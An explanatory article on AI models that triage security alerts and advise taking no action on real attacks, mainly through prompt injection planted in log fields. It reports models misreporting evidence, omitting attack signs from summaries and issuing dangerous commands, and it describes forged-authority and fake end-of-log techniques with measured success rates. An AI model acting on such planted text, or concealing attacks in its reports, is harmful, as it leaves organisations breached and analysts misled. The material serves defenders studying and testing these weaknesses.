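# When a language model recommends no action on a real attack: unsafe advice in automated incident response

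## Security operations, language model assistants and the advice to do nothing

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. The team works from logs, the records that servers, laptops and network equipment keep of their activity. Software uses these logs to raise alerts, far more than the team can study closely. In recent years, security software companies have therefore added large language models to their products. These are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The model reads an alert and the surrounding logs, then writes a verdict, an explanation or a suggested response.

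Doing nothing is often the right suggestion, because most alerts have innocent causes. A recommendation is unsafe when it advises taking no action on a real attack, or not passing it to a human analyst. An attacker can provoke such advice by planting misleading text in the logs, but models also give it when nobody is manipulating them.

### One alert, from log line to containment

Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and an attacker types database commands into it instead of a product name. If the site's code inserts visitors' text directly into a database query, the database runs the commands and may return the customer list. Security people call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to query databases.

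For each request, the web server writes a line to its log with the time, the network address that sent the request, the search text, and the status code and size of the reply. The line usually also includes the name of the visitor's browser and the address of the page the visitor came from. The server fills in the time, status code and size, but the visitor's software supplies the search text, browser name and referring page, and it can supply false values. So the attacker has written both the attack and much of the text beside it in the log.

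The line then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and raises alerts based on them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) explains that SIEM tools rely mainly on fixed rules, thresholds and signatures of known suspicious behaviour. One of the shop's rules matches database keywords in search text, so the line triggers an alert for possible SQL injection.

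The next step is alert triage, in which an analyst makes the first decision on an alert. The analyst either dismisses it, which closes it without further investigation, or escalates it for deeper investigation. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, do the triage. Tier 2 investigates what they escalate, and Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for threats. For the shop's alert, a careful Tier 1 analyst would check the size of the reply, since a reply far larger than an ordinary page of search results suggests that the database disclosed data it should not have. They would also check what else the same address had requested.

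If the alert is escalated, a Tier 2 analyst works out what data the attacker took and whether they have gained a lasting foothold on the server. The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. The team then removes the attacker, repairs the search page and restores service. The team does all this with incomplete information. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) notes that responders usually have only partial traces in logs and alerts and don't know the full scope of the attack.

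### Why most alerts are benign

An alert on a real attack is a true positive. Microsoft defines a false positive as a file or process that its software identified as malicious although it is no threat, and a false negative as a real threat that the software failed to detect. The same terms apply to verdicts on alerts, so dismissing a real attack as harmless produces a false negative. Microsoft gives analysts a separate category for expected activity, such as security tests, where the suspicious behaviour did occur but somebody had authorised it. In the shop, an alert on a hired tester who tries SQL injection on the search box belongs in this category. An alert on a customer whose search for a database textbook happens to contain words that look suspicious is a false positive.

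Most alerts are harmless. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, says that the vast majority turn out to be false or benign positives, though someone must review each one before dismissing it. Microsoft says that at least nine in ten emails that employees report as suspicious are harmless. Both companies sell tools that promise to reduce this work, but simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop receives 100,000 requests in a day, of which 10 are attacks, and that its rule catches every attack and wrongly flags only one ordinary request in a thousand. Even this very good rule raises about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are false, because ordinary requests so heavily outnumber attacks.

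Accuracy alone can therefore be a misleading measure of triage. An analyst or model that dismissed every alert that day without reading it would be correct on about 91% of them but would miss every attack.

### Four jobs for a model

Language models do four different jobs in this workflow, and a mistake in each of them reaches the analyst by a different route.

The simplest task is labelling, in which the model marks an event as malicious or benign, perhaps with a confidence score. The label changes the order of the analyst's queue, so the analyst sees the shop's alert first if it is labelled malicious and last, or never, if it is labelled benign. A wrong label is a misclassification, and the dangerous kind is labelling a malicious event benign. The suppression rate is the share of truly malicious events that the model mislabels in this way.

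A model's summary of an incident changes what the analyst knows, because the analyst reads a paragraph instead of forty log lines. If the paragraph omits the size of the server's reply, the analyst misses the best clue that an injection succeeded, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

A recommendation such as "block this address and take the search page offline" gives the analyst work to do, while "no action needed" gives them permission to move on to the next alert. The unsafe recommendation rate (URR) is the share of truly malicious events for which the model gives an unsafe recommendation. Hammar and colleagues built a system that recommends responses to incidents. They trained a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, on 68,000 question-and-answer examples about incidents, had it propose several candidate actions, and then used it to predict which would lead to the fastest recovery.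 On logs from incidents in the published literature, they report recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of larger general models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5. But their system assumes that an incident has occurred and plans the recovery. Advice to do nothing has its main effect during triage, when analysts decide whether an event needs a response at all.

The fourth job is to carry out a response. The analyst learns of a decision instead of making it. One current example is vulnerability shielding, a preview feature described in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). It places temporary protections around systems with known weaknesses and applies controls autonomously during an active attack.

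Products tend to combine these jobs. The triage feature that CrowdStrike (2025) added to its assistant, Charlotte AI, gives a priority level, a true-or-false-positive label and a recommended action together. A separate workflow tool can carry out containment. An analyst who sees "low priority", "false positive" and "close" on one screen may think that three separate findings agree, when a single misjudgement could have produced them all.

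In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of autonomy, from a model that gives one fixed answer to one request up to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously, and they rate the security risk as rising with autonomy. This scale is an incomplete guide to the risk from dismissals, which also depends heavily on what the customer has connected to the model's output. Even a model at the lowest level, which only ever outputs the word "benign", can end an investigation if a fixed rule closes every alert that carries the word.

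### What "no action" does

Once a person accepts a model's recommendation of "no action", or software applies it, the alert is marked resolved and leaves the queue of open work. Nobody then pulls the database logs or blocks the attacker's address, so the recommendation is less mild than it looks. In the shop, the search box still runs the attacker's database commands, and the attacker can return in the evening for the rest of the customer list.

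If a SOC wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner complains within minutes, but nobody complains about a wrongly dismissed alert because only the attackers know it was genuine. The error comes to light if the attacker later triggers another rule, if someone rechecks closed alerts, or if outsiders, such as customers whose card details have turned up for sale, report a problem. Until then, the dismissal improves the SOC's own figures by shortening the queue and the average time to close an alert.

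Microsoft argues in its guidance on Security Copilot, its family of AI tools for security teams, that none of the six agents it covers takes an irreversible action. Three of them change the status of alerts or incidents, which the company calls easy to reverse. The status is easy to change back, but somebody must first suspect the error, and the attack continues in the meantime. An analyst who reopens the alert the next morning corrects the record but does little about the damage already done. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, to lock systems or spread through a network. Microsoft (2026) describes a recent phishing campaign that unfolded in 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

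A mistaken dismissal may also affect later alerts. Microsoft encourages analysts to classify false positives because the classifications help it improve detection. A real attack classified as a false positive gives Microsoft a wrong example to learn from.

### Which products can close an alert

Among widely used products, Microsoft's have the most explicit authority to dismiss alerts. Its Security Alert Triage Agent, an extension of the earlier Phishing Triage Agent, starts whenever a supported alert appears in Defender, the company's security platform. According to Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 or earlier, the agent classifies an apparent false alarm as a false positive and resolves it without waiting for an analyst. Alerts it judges malicious stay open for a person to investigate. The function was generally available for emails that users report and in preview for a list of cloud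 and identity alerts. SQL injection itself is not on that list, but a successful injection might later trigger alerts that are, such as the one for a database process that starts another program.

Automatic closing of alerts predates language models. The same setup instructions include switching off a built-in rule that resolves reported-email alerts, because the agent skips anything already resolved. The model adds a judgement on each case, which is a new source of error.

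Two more agents in Microsoft's guidance, one for data leaks and one for insider risks, may also resolve alerts. Microsoft describes the agents in this guidance as prerelease products and tells customers to review an agent's decisions before acting on its outputs. This advice works poorly when an agent dismisses an alert, because the agent has already acted and the analyst has no next step that would naturally prompt a review.

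Microsoft claims that the phishing agent typically clears over 95% of reported emails, but a clearance rate alone doesn't show whether the agent's decisions are correct. The agent could be making no mistakes if more than 95% of the reports are harmless, but if only 90% are, it is also closing reports of real attacks. In November 2026 the company released Microsoft Perception, a set of coordinated security agents, and claims that its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. The announcement describes a verdict with reasons for analysts to review, but doesn't make clear whether this agent also closes alerts itself. A companion agent investigates confirmed threats and recommends containment.

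Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes the company's Triage and Investigation Agent, which gives a verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps, so on its own it advises rather than closes alerts. The agent first assesses the alert's own details and metadata. If it rates the alert low risk at this stage, it ends the investigation before checking outside threat intelligence or reconstructing what ran on the machine, which limits the evidence that anyone will see.

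The power to close an alert comes from the customer's playbook, a predefined sequence of steps that software runs for a given kind of alert. In the example in Google's *Agentic Automation*, a true positive leads to steps such as isolating a machine or blocking a user, a high-confidence false positive leads to closing the alert, and a lower-confidence one goes to an analyst. In a SOC that copied this example, if the assistant confidently mislabeled the shop's alert as a false positive, the playbook would close it with no human involved.

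CrowdStrike similarly leaves the choice to the customer. According to its *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI's prebuilt agents by default only produce information, summaries and recommendations, and security teams use their own playbooks to decide whether to escalate, close or reroute an alert. Other vendors supply a ready-made closing action. ServiceNow's *Security incident wrap up generator AI agent*, for example, includes a tool that closes a security incident as a false positive.

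CrowdStrike also advertises a decision accuracy above 98%. According to its footnote, this measures how often the model's triage matches that of the company's expert analysts. Google also evaluates its agent by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. Such agreement is informative, but it doesn't distinguish between dismissing a real attack and flagging a harmless alert. CrowdStrike estimated in 2025 that the feature saves the average customer over 40 hours a week at five minutes an alert, which implies at least 480 alerts a week. At 98% agreement, the model and the experts would differ on about ten of them. If a tenth of the 480 alerts were real attacks and the model wrongly dismissed all ten, it would miss about one attack in five. It would miss none if all ten were harmless alerts that it had flagged as attacks.

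Vendors promise human control over the most consequential steps. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that teams must approve Perception's high-impact actions, and Google says that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact ones. TechInformed observed that a Google announcement of its agents gave neither false-positive rates nor detailed criteria for when containment needs a person's approval. Taking a server offline sounds more "high-impact" than closing an alert about one, and a SOC that reads the phrase that way will require approval for containment but let the system dismiss alerts unattended.

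## How an attacker's text reaches the model and changes its advice

When software dismisses alerts without human review, an attacker who can influence the model's verdict can end the investigation of their own attack. They only need to write to a log field that the model will later read, which doesn't require breaking into the SOC's systems. Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in data that a model reads, rather than typed by its user. Log-borne injection is the kind hidden in log fields.

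### From the search box to the prompt

Suppose the shop's attacker sends a false browser name along with the database commands, and the name contains a sentence meant for the model. The web server records the name unchanged, and the SIEM splits the log line into named fields and stores them. Both programs treat the name as a string of characters, so the sentence doesn't affect them, and the database keywords still trigger an alert.

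The assistant then assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. The prompt starts with the developer's instructions, which might describe the model as a security analyst and ask it to recommend a response. The alert and the surrounding log lines follow. In the simplest design tested in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), the software writes out each field's name and value and joins them into one message.

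The model receives the developer's instructions, the server's measurements and the attacker's sentence as one stream of text. It has to infer from the wording and layout which parts are instructions and which are evidence. If it treats the attacker's sentence as guidance, it may write "no action needed", and an analyst or a playbook may then close the alert.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* compares this weakness to SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm way to separate instructions from other text.

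### What an outsider can write

An attacker can fill many log fields without an account, and often with a request that fails.

| Log field | How an outsider fills it |
|---|---|
| User agent (browser name) | Sends a request with a browser name of their choice |
| Web address | Requests any page, including one that doesn't exist |
| Message body | Submits a form or other data |
| DNS name | Causes a computer to look up a domain name they chose |
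| Attempted username | Tries to log in |
| Error message | Sends input that makes the application fail and record the input |

LevelBlue, a security company, tested several of these fields in log entries dated August 2025. Its tester planted text in a user agent, a web address, the username of a failed remote login, and the username and domain of a failed Windows login. Three unnamed models summarised the entries, and each replaced the true network address with a false one. In the Windows test, the model also attributed the failed login to a different computer, so an analyst who relied on the summary would have investigated the wrong machine. The Windows fields held far more text than the 20-character limit the tester had found in the documentation. These are single demonstrations, so they show that planted text can change a model's summary but not how often it does.

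Text that an outsider writes into a field may not reach the model intact. Pandey and Bhujang note that real logging systems truncate and reformat entries, which may help or hinder an attacker. In *Poisoning the SOC*, prepared for the DEF CON 34 security conference, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a production SIEM and tested whether text in each one steers the agents that read it. The possible results he lists include suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never reach a conclusion, and misuse of the agent's own tools.

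### What the attacker needs, and why logs differ from web pages

Pandey and Bhujang assume a fairly weak attacker, who can send traffic to the organisation's public services but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log entry once the SIEM has collected it. The attacker knows that a model reads the logs but doesn't know the exact prompt. The model can't run commands, delete evidence or change anything in the SIEM, so the attacker can only do harm through the model's labels, summaries and recommendations.

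Most earlier research on indirect prompt injection concerned web pages and documents, where the attacker has to place text somewhere and hope that a user's assistant opens it. An attacker can get text into logs just by sending traffic, because the organisation's own systems record whatever arrives. Blocking the request may not help, since security tools commonly log what they block.

A triage assistant should also expect attackers to have written part of its evidence, whereas an assistant that summarises web pages can treat a malicious page as an exception. The triage assistant's developers can't discard everything an outsider wrote. In the shop's case, the search text contains the database commands, and without them the model would have much less reason to suspect an attack.

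An attacker can put the attack and the text meant to excuse it in the same request, so the alert that shows the model the attack also shows it the planted text. This is risky for the attacker too, because a browser name that contains a message to an analyst looks suspicious to anyone who reads the raw line. Eye Security tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that stored outsiders' text in logs it might later read. In Eye Security's sandbox, the agent noticed the planted text and raised a warning. OpenClaw's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

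### Orders, authorities and false endings

Pandey and Bhujang sort planted text into four classes, which differ in what the text imitates:

- A direct order tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the event harmless.
- A persona hijack imitates a person in authority, such as a SOC administrator who has supposedly approved the activity.
- Context manipulation imitates the structure of trusted output, for example with a marker that appears to end the log, followed by what looks like a final verdict.
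- An obfuscated payload imitates encoded or system-generated content.

They tested these classes on synthetic logs with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Direct orders never led the model to label an attack benign, but claims of authority often did. False endings were especially effective when the model wrote summaries. Claims of authority and false endings also led the model to advise taking no action. The imitation of encoded content failed, but its instruction was ordinary text with a misleading prefix, so the test gives little evidence about text that an attacker has actually encoded.

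Direct orders probably fail partly because of safety training, which Pandey and Bhujang point out commonly targets the best-known wording of such orders. An order to ignore the rules also openly conflicts with the developer's instructions and contains no information about whether the event is an attack.

The shop's hired tester sends the same database commands as a criminal, so the commands alone do not show whether the activity is authorised. A note from an administrator seems to supply that information, and if it were genuine, "no action needed" would be the right advice. The model can therefore recognise SQL injection and still recommend doing nothing. Pandey and Bhujang similarly say that the forged authority changes how the model weighs the evidence, even though the signs of the attack are still visible.

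A forged end-of-log marker makes the text after it look like it came from the assistant's own software or an earlier analyst. If that text is a verdict, the question may seem settled. In one test, a log entry contained an obvious SQL injection followed by a forged marker. GPT-4o-mini called the entry routine traffic and reported that it had already been classified as benign.

Pandey and Bhujang inferred these explanations from the model's outputs, not its internal workings, but tests on a different task are consistent with them. In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to fix faults and can run commands. Users can often add text to such logs by entering input that causes an application error. Shah intercepted the models' commands before they ran. GPT-4o resisted a blatant override in all five trials, but in all five trials of another case it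 issued a planted command that resembled a step from a company procedure. Another model, Devstral 2, justified a planted command by stating that the logs documented the solution.

Some models may follow operational text no matter who wrote it. Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of Shah's trials on harmless logs, which contained no planted text. Some of these logs were reports of resolved incidents and listed repairs that staff had already made.

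Shah also found that detecting planted text doesn't always make it harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but in 31 trials it issued other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued none in 50 trials on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials but also in 18% of the trials on harmless logs, so planted text may not explain them. Both comparisons are rough because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns that he hadn't validated.

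The log format can mislead filters as well as models. Shah ran the planted texts through commercial prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 texts inside log entries and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts without the log formatting.

Stricter data formats don't reliably solve the problem either. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Yusuke Nakajima (2026) studied agents that investigate compromised computers and receive their evidence in JSON, a format that separates labelled pieces of data with brackets and quotation marks. He showed that planted text can imitate these boundaries, so that the agent mistakes part of the evidence for a separate message. The agents then hid malicious activity, reported harmless programs as malicious or misused their own tools. Nakajima assumes a stronger attacker than Pandey and Bhujang do, one who has already broken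 into a Windows computer. Agents hid evidence much less often when the analyst demanded a fixed output format than when the request was casual.

Sophena Wilson of Microsoft built a triage agent and altered only one piece of evidence in each trial. She reports in *The Weight of Evidence* that a single field under the attacker's control can change the agent's verdict while its reasoning remains coherent, so an analyst may find nothing wrong with the explanation. She recommends that SOCs monitor silent closures before they monitor noisy escalations.

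### Text that waits and text in pieces

The model may read the planted text months after it arrives, because the SIEM may keep log entries that long and an analyst may ask the assistant about them long after the attacker has left. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this passive prompt injection in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested it on three commercial models with 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained adversarial text. One of the goals they tested was concealing the attacker's activity.

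Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes the same delay in a real product. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, planted text in the user agent of a web request, and Google's cloud service stored it in the customer's logs. When a user later asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, about the logs, the stored text could make it display a deceptive link, even if the user had only asked an innocent question about recent activity. The user had to click for further details to see the full log entry, so they could easily read the answer without seeing the planted text.

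Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. The fix stops the assistant from making links in its log summaries clickable. This makes phishing harder, but it wouldn't stop planted text from causing the assistant to describe an attack as harmless.

Large log stores don't fit into a prompt, so many assistants first search for the entries most relevant to the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this setup on five small open models, including Mistral 7B, using planted text that tried to insert an attacker's contact address into a summary. No attack succeeded when the search missed the planted entry, because the model never saw it. Even when the search found the entry, the models often ignored it, especially among 50 or 100 entries. The attack worked best with only ten entries in the pool, which is awkward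 for defenders because a good investigation narrows the logs to a few relevant lines.

An attacker can also split the text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds only fragments, each of which may look harmless, but the model reads the entries together and can combine them. Karanjai and colleagues call this context stitching, and it succeeded in most of their tests. The attack works only if the fragments end up in the same prompt, so the search step can also prevent it by retrieving only some of them.

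### Error reports, tickets and knowledge bases

IT operations teams use similar agents to diagnose faults from telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and records of how requests pass through a system. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that an outsider can use this telemetry to make an agent harm the system it maintains.

Pasquini and colleagues consider an attacker who knows nothing about the agent and can only use the organisation's public website or other public interfaces. By sending faulty requests, the attacker makes the application record errors that contain planted text. The text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggests a repair. The attacker then causes enough further errors to trigger an alert, which starts the agent. In their example, the agent recommends replacing the database software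 with an older version that has a known security hole.

Here the planted text supplies the cause and remedy the agent is looking for, without ordering it to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to meet a stated goal through an unintended shortcut. They report that it worked against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Checking the format of each log entry doesn't prevent the attack, because it doesn't depend on malformed entries. The study concerned harmful repairs rather than dismissals, but a false cause could also make inaction look reasonable, as a cover story does when it offers an innocent explanation without an instruction.

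Besides logs, an attacker's text can reach the model through tickets and chat messages, which Pasquini and colleagues note can also start an agent. If the shop's support form opens a ticket automatically, any visitor can write text that the agent will read. Knowledge bases pose a slower risk. A SOC that saves its assistant's reports for use in later cases might save the attacker's explanation with them, and the text would then appear to come from the SOC itself.

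Tests of a technique called Ghostjacking showed a faster version of this. According to SC Media, the security company Tenet planted text in error reports held by Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. Sentry's agent repeated the attacker's supposed solution as its own finding. A second agent, the coding assistant Cursor, acted on that finding and ran a malicious software package. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) describes the same technique applied to logs, alerts and monitoring data.

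### Sightings outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own test systems. Tenable and Tenet worked with real products, but they also demonstrated what an attacker could do. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that nobody has confirmed the use of Ghostjacking against a working system.

The clearest real-world example is a malware sample described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The malware's author had included a direct order for AI models to ignore their instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to evade AI detection. The order failed against both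 models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked unfinished, and Check Point could only guess at its author's motives. The order was in the program's code rather than in a log, so the case is evidence that somebody outside a research team had the idea, but not that it had worked on a SOC.

An example closer to the SOC setting comes from the security company Sygnia. According to Nakajima, Sygnia reported that comments inside a script had caused an AI tool to leave obvious signs of an attack out of its summary for analysts. Nakajima presents this as a successful manipulation but doesn't name an intrusion in which a criminal used it.

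Planted text already influences assistants in commercial use. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. When a user clicks the button, their assistant receives an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it first. This differs from an attack on incident response because the companies were promoting themselves and their text travelled through web links rather than logs.

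None of these reports documents a real intrusion in which text in a log led a SOC's model to dismiss the attack. But such a case would be hard to find, because it would leave only a closed alert with a plausible explanation.

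## How often models advise no action when logs carry planted text

No intrusion using planted text has been documented, so the only figures on how often it works come from experiments. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the May 2026 preprint in which Pandey and Bhujang set out their four classes of planted text, most directly measured advice to do nothing. When the text imitated an administrator's approval or the structure of trusted output, their undefended model gave unsafe advice on more than a third of the attacks.

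### Forty-eight conditions

Pandey and Bhujang combined the four classes of text with four ways of prompting the model and three tasks, which makes 48 conditions. The tasks were to label events as malicious or benign, to summarise them, and to recommend what to do, which they call remediation.

Each condition used 200 program-generated log entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless activity. The program's field structure and attack categories came from CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, two public research datasets on network attacks, but it didn't replay their traffic. Because the entries were synthetic, the researchers knew the right answer for each one, which a security operations center rarely does.

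The experiment used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model picks the most probable next word every time, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer on each run. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but rerunning a prompt reveals little about how the model would respond to a slightly different one.

One of the four ways of prompting, the naive prompt, has no defence and serves as the baseline. Structured prompting generally separates the log data visibly from the developer's instructions. Pandey and Bhujang ranked two other defences above structured prompting. They ranked constrained output, which limits the form of the model's answer, as the strongest.

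### Three ways to count a success

Each task needs its own measure, and all three are simple fractions:

- URR = malicious events that receive an unsafe recommendation ÷ all malicious events
- Suppression rate = malicious events that the model labels benign ÷ all malicious events
- Injection success rate = attempts in which the output shows the effect the planted text aimed for ÷ all attempts

The injection success rate is the broadest of these measures. It can cover summaries, which have no single label or recommendation to score, and it can be averaged across tasks.

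The URR and the suppression rate exclude harmless events, so neither changes just because the proportion of attacks does. This is useful because attacks made up 60% of the synthetic entries but make up a far smaller share of real alerts. However, a model could get a perfect URR of 0% by telling the analyst to investigate everything, which would make it useless for triage. For this reason, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that researchers should check whether a defence preserves a model's general usefulness as well as whether it stops attacks.

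### The rate of unsafe advice

Without a defence, forged authority led GPT-4o-mini to give an unsafe recommendation on 34% of the attacks, and forged structure did so on 39%. Under constrained output, the rates were 20% and 10%.

Take the highest of these figures. Since 39% of 120 is 46.8, the model gave unsafe advice on about 47 of the 120 attacks. Another 120 attacks from the same generator would have produced a somewhat different count, and the standard error estimates by how much:

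√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 30% to 48%. It accounts only for chance variation in which attacks the generator produced. A different model, a reworded prompt or real logs could move the rate well outside that range.

The same calculation for forged authority gives about 41 attacks and an interval from 26% to 42%. That is only about six attacks fewer than for forged structure, which is too small a difference to show that either kind of text produces unsafe advice more often. Constrained output has a much clearer effect on forged structure. It reduces the count from about 47 attacks to 12, a far larger fall than chance would normally produce.

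Ten of the shop's 110 daily alerts were attacks. If every attacker planted such text and the shop's model behaved like the one in the experiment, a URR of 39% would mean unsafe advice on about four attacks a day.

The URR is measured per event, though, and an intrusion usually causes several events. Suppose the shop's attacker triggers three alerts and needs the model to dismiss all of them. If the model's errors were independent, the attacker would succeed only about 6% of the time (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.06). In practice, the model would probably read the same planted text in all three alerts, so if the text misled it once, it might well do so again. The chance of hiding the whole intrusion could then be much closer to 39%.

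### Defences that don't improve in order

A SOC might expect each stronger defence to lower the URR further. For forged authority, this didn't happen:

| Prompting | URR with forged authority | Attacks out of 120 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prompt | 34% | 41 |
| Structured prompting | 11% | 13 |
| Next defence in the ranking | 21% | 25 |
| Constrained output | 20% | 24 |

The cautious reading is that the two higher-ranked defences gave no more protection against forged authority than structured prompting did, though they may not have made matters worse. Their rates of unsafe advice were nearly double that of structured prompting, but the gap of ten percentage points is about a dozen attacks. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of nine points between two independent samples of 120, and an experiment with 48 conditions offers many opportunities for a difference this large.

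Constrained output cut the URR by about three-quarters for forged structure but by only about two-fifths for forged authority. One plausible explanation is that a fixed answer format leaves the model less room to continue a forged verdict as if the model had written it. A false claim that somebody approved the activity can still mislead the model in any format, because it changes the model's assessment of the event.

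Pandey and Bhujang report that injection success, averaged across all classes and tasks, fell from 26.6% with the naive prompt to 11.8% with their strongest defence. Each average covers 12 conditions with uneven results, including direct orders, which never changed a label. An attacker has no reason to choose among the four classes at random, so the success rate of the most effective text is more useful to a defender than the mean.

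### Labels and summaries

The model's vulnerability depended heavily on what it had to write:

| Task and measure | Planted text | Naive prompt | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (URR) | Forged authority | 34% | 20% |
| Recommendation (URR) | Forged structure | 39% | 10% |
| Summary (injection success rate) | Forged structure | 96% | 38% |
| All tasks (mean injection success rate) | All four classes | 26.6% | 11.8% |

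When the task was to label events, forged authority led the undefended model to call 68% of the attacks benign, or about 82 of 120. With direct orders, the rate was 0% under every defence. The attacks therefore can't have been hard to recognise, and forged authority probably accounts for nearly all of the errors. This inference could be wrong, because a blatant order might make the model more cautious, and so more accurate than it would be on a clean log.

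The figures for recommendations are harder to interpret because all 48 conditions included planted text, so none measured how often GPT-4o-mini would give unsafe advice about the same attacks without it. Some of the 39% might be poor advice that the model would have given anyway. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), every standard approach to automated triage missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts in a test without planted text. That test used different data and systems, so its figure can't serve as the missing baseline, but it shows why one is needed.

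Pandey and Bhujang call summarisation the riskiest of the three tasks. This is probably because a summary is supposed to restate its source, so if an attacker plants a verdict in a log entry, the model can repeat it almost unchanged and still seem to be doing its job. A label has room for only one judgement, and a recommendation requires the model to work out a course of action from the evidence. The fall from 96% to 38% under constrained output fits this explanation, because a tighter format leaves less space for copied text.

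The 96% and the 39% measure different outcomes, so summaries aren't necessarily two and a half times as dangerous. A summary that repeats the attacker's claim may still mention the database commands, and a careful analyst could notice the contradiction. But a hurried analyst could read "already classified as benign" and close the alert without asking for a recommendation. The URR wouldn't count that dismissal, because the model never recommended it.

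### What older results failed to predict

Besides GPT-4o-mini, Pandey and Bhujang tested a simulated analyst, an ordinary program that stood in for a language model and always gave the same response to the same input. Developers can use such a program to check their testing software without paying for a model. The simulated analyst's predictions of how a model would behave were based on earlier research and were badly wrong, especially for direct orders.

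*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack as a change to the data that makes an application carry out the attacker's task instead of its own. The experiments covered five attacks, ten models and seven tasks, such as detecting spam. The most effective attack combined a false sign that the model had finished its task with an order to ignore its previous instructions. It worked consistently across tasks, and none of the ten defences tested was sufficient.

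Developers have since trained models to resist such orders. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares earlier language models to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. It proposes training models to rank instructions by their source and follow the more privileged one when two conflict. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), that model was the first in the company's API to receive this training. The model in the SOC experiment had therefore been trained specifically to resist the kind of text that the simulated analyst expected to work.

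This training probably explains part of the 0% for direct orders, although Pandey and Bhujang didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with an otherwise identical model that lacked it. The training is less suited to defending against forged authority, because ranking instructions doesn't determine whether the model should believe a false fact.

A SOC that relied on the older results could therefore overestimate the danger from direct orders. It could also test its assistant only with direct orders, see them all fail, and conclude that the assistant is safe. GPT-4o-mini would have scored perfectly on labels in such a test while remaining vulnerable to forged authority in 68% of cases. The GPT-4o-mini results will also become outdated. Pandey and Bhujang advise repeating the tests on a real model whenever the model or the prompt changes.

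### One small model from 2024

GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, nearly two years before the preprint. OpenAI presented it as a small, cheap model for tasks that involve many calls or large amounts of text. Reading logs is such a task, so a SOC might well choose a model of this class to save money. But the experiment can't show how larger or newer models behave.

Synthetic logs also bypass a real SIEM, which might truncate the planted text or show it beside other entries from the same address that make the attack obvious. Seymour ran tests on a production SIEM to separate realistic effects from theoretical ones.

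The model in the experiment had no tools, so it had to judge a claim of authorisation from the text it was given. An assistant with access to the shop's records could look for a contract with a security tester and find none. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an agent that investigated with tools kept 47% of attacks for review, compared with 30% without tools. It also let through more false positives, 18.7 a day instead of 2.7. Tools might lower the URR for forged authority, but they would also give planted text more ways to cause harm.

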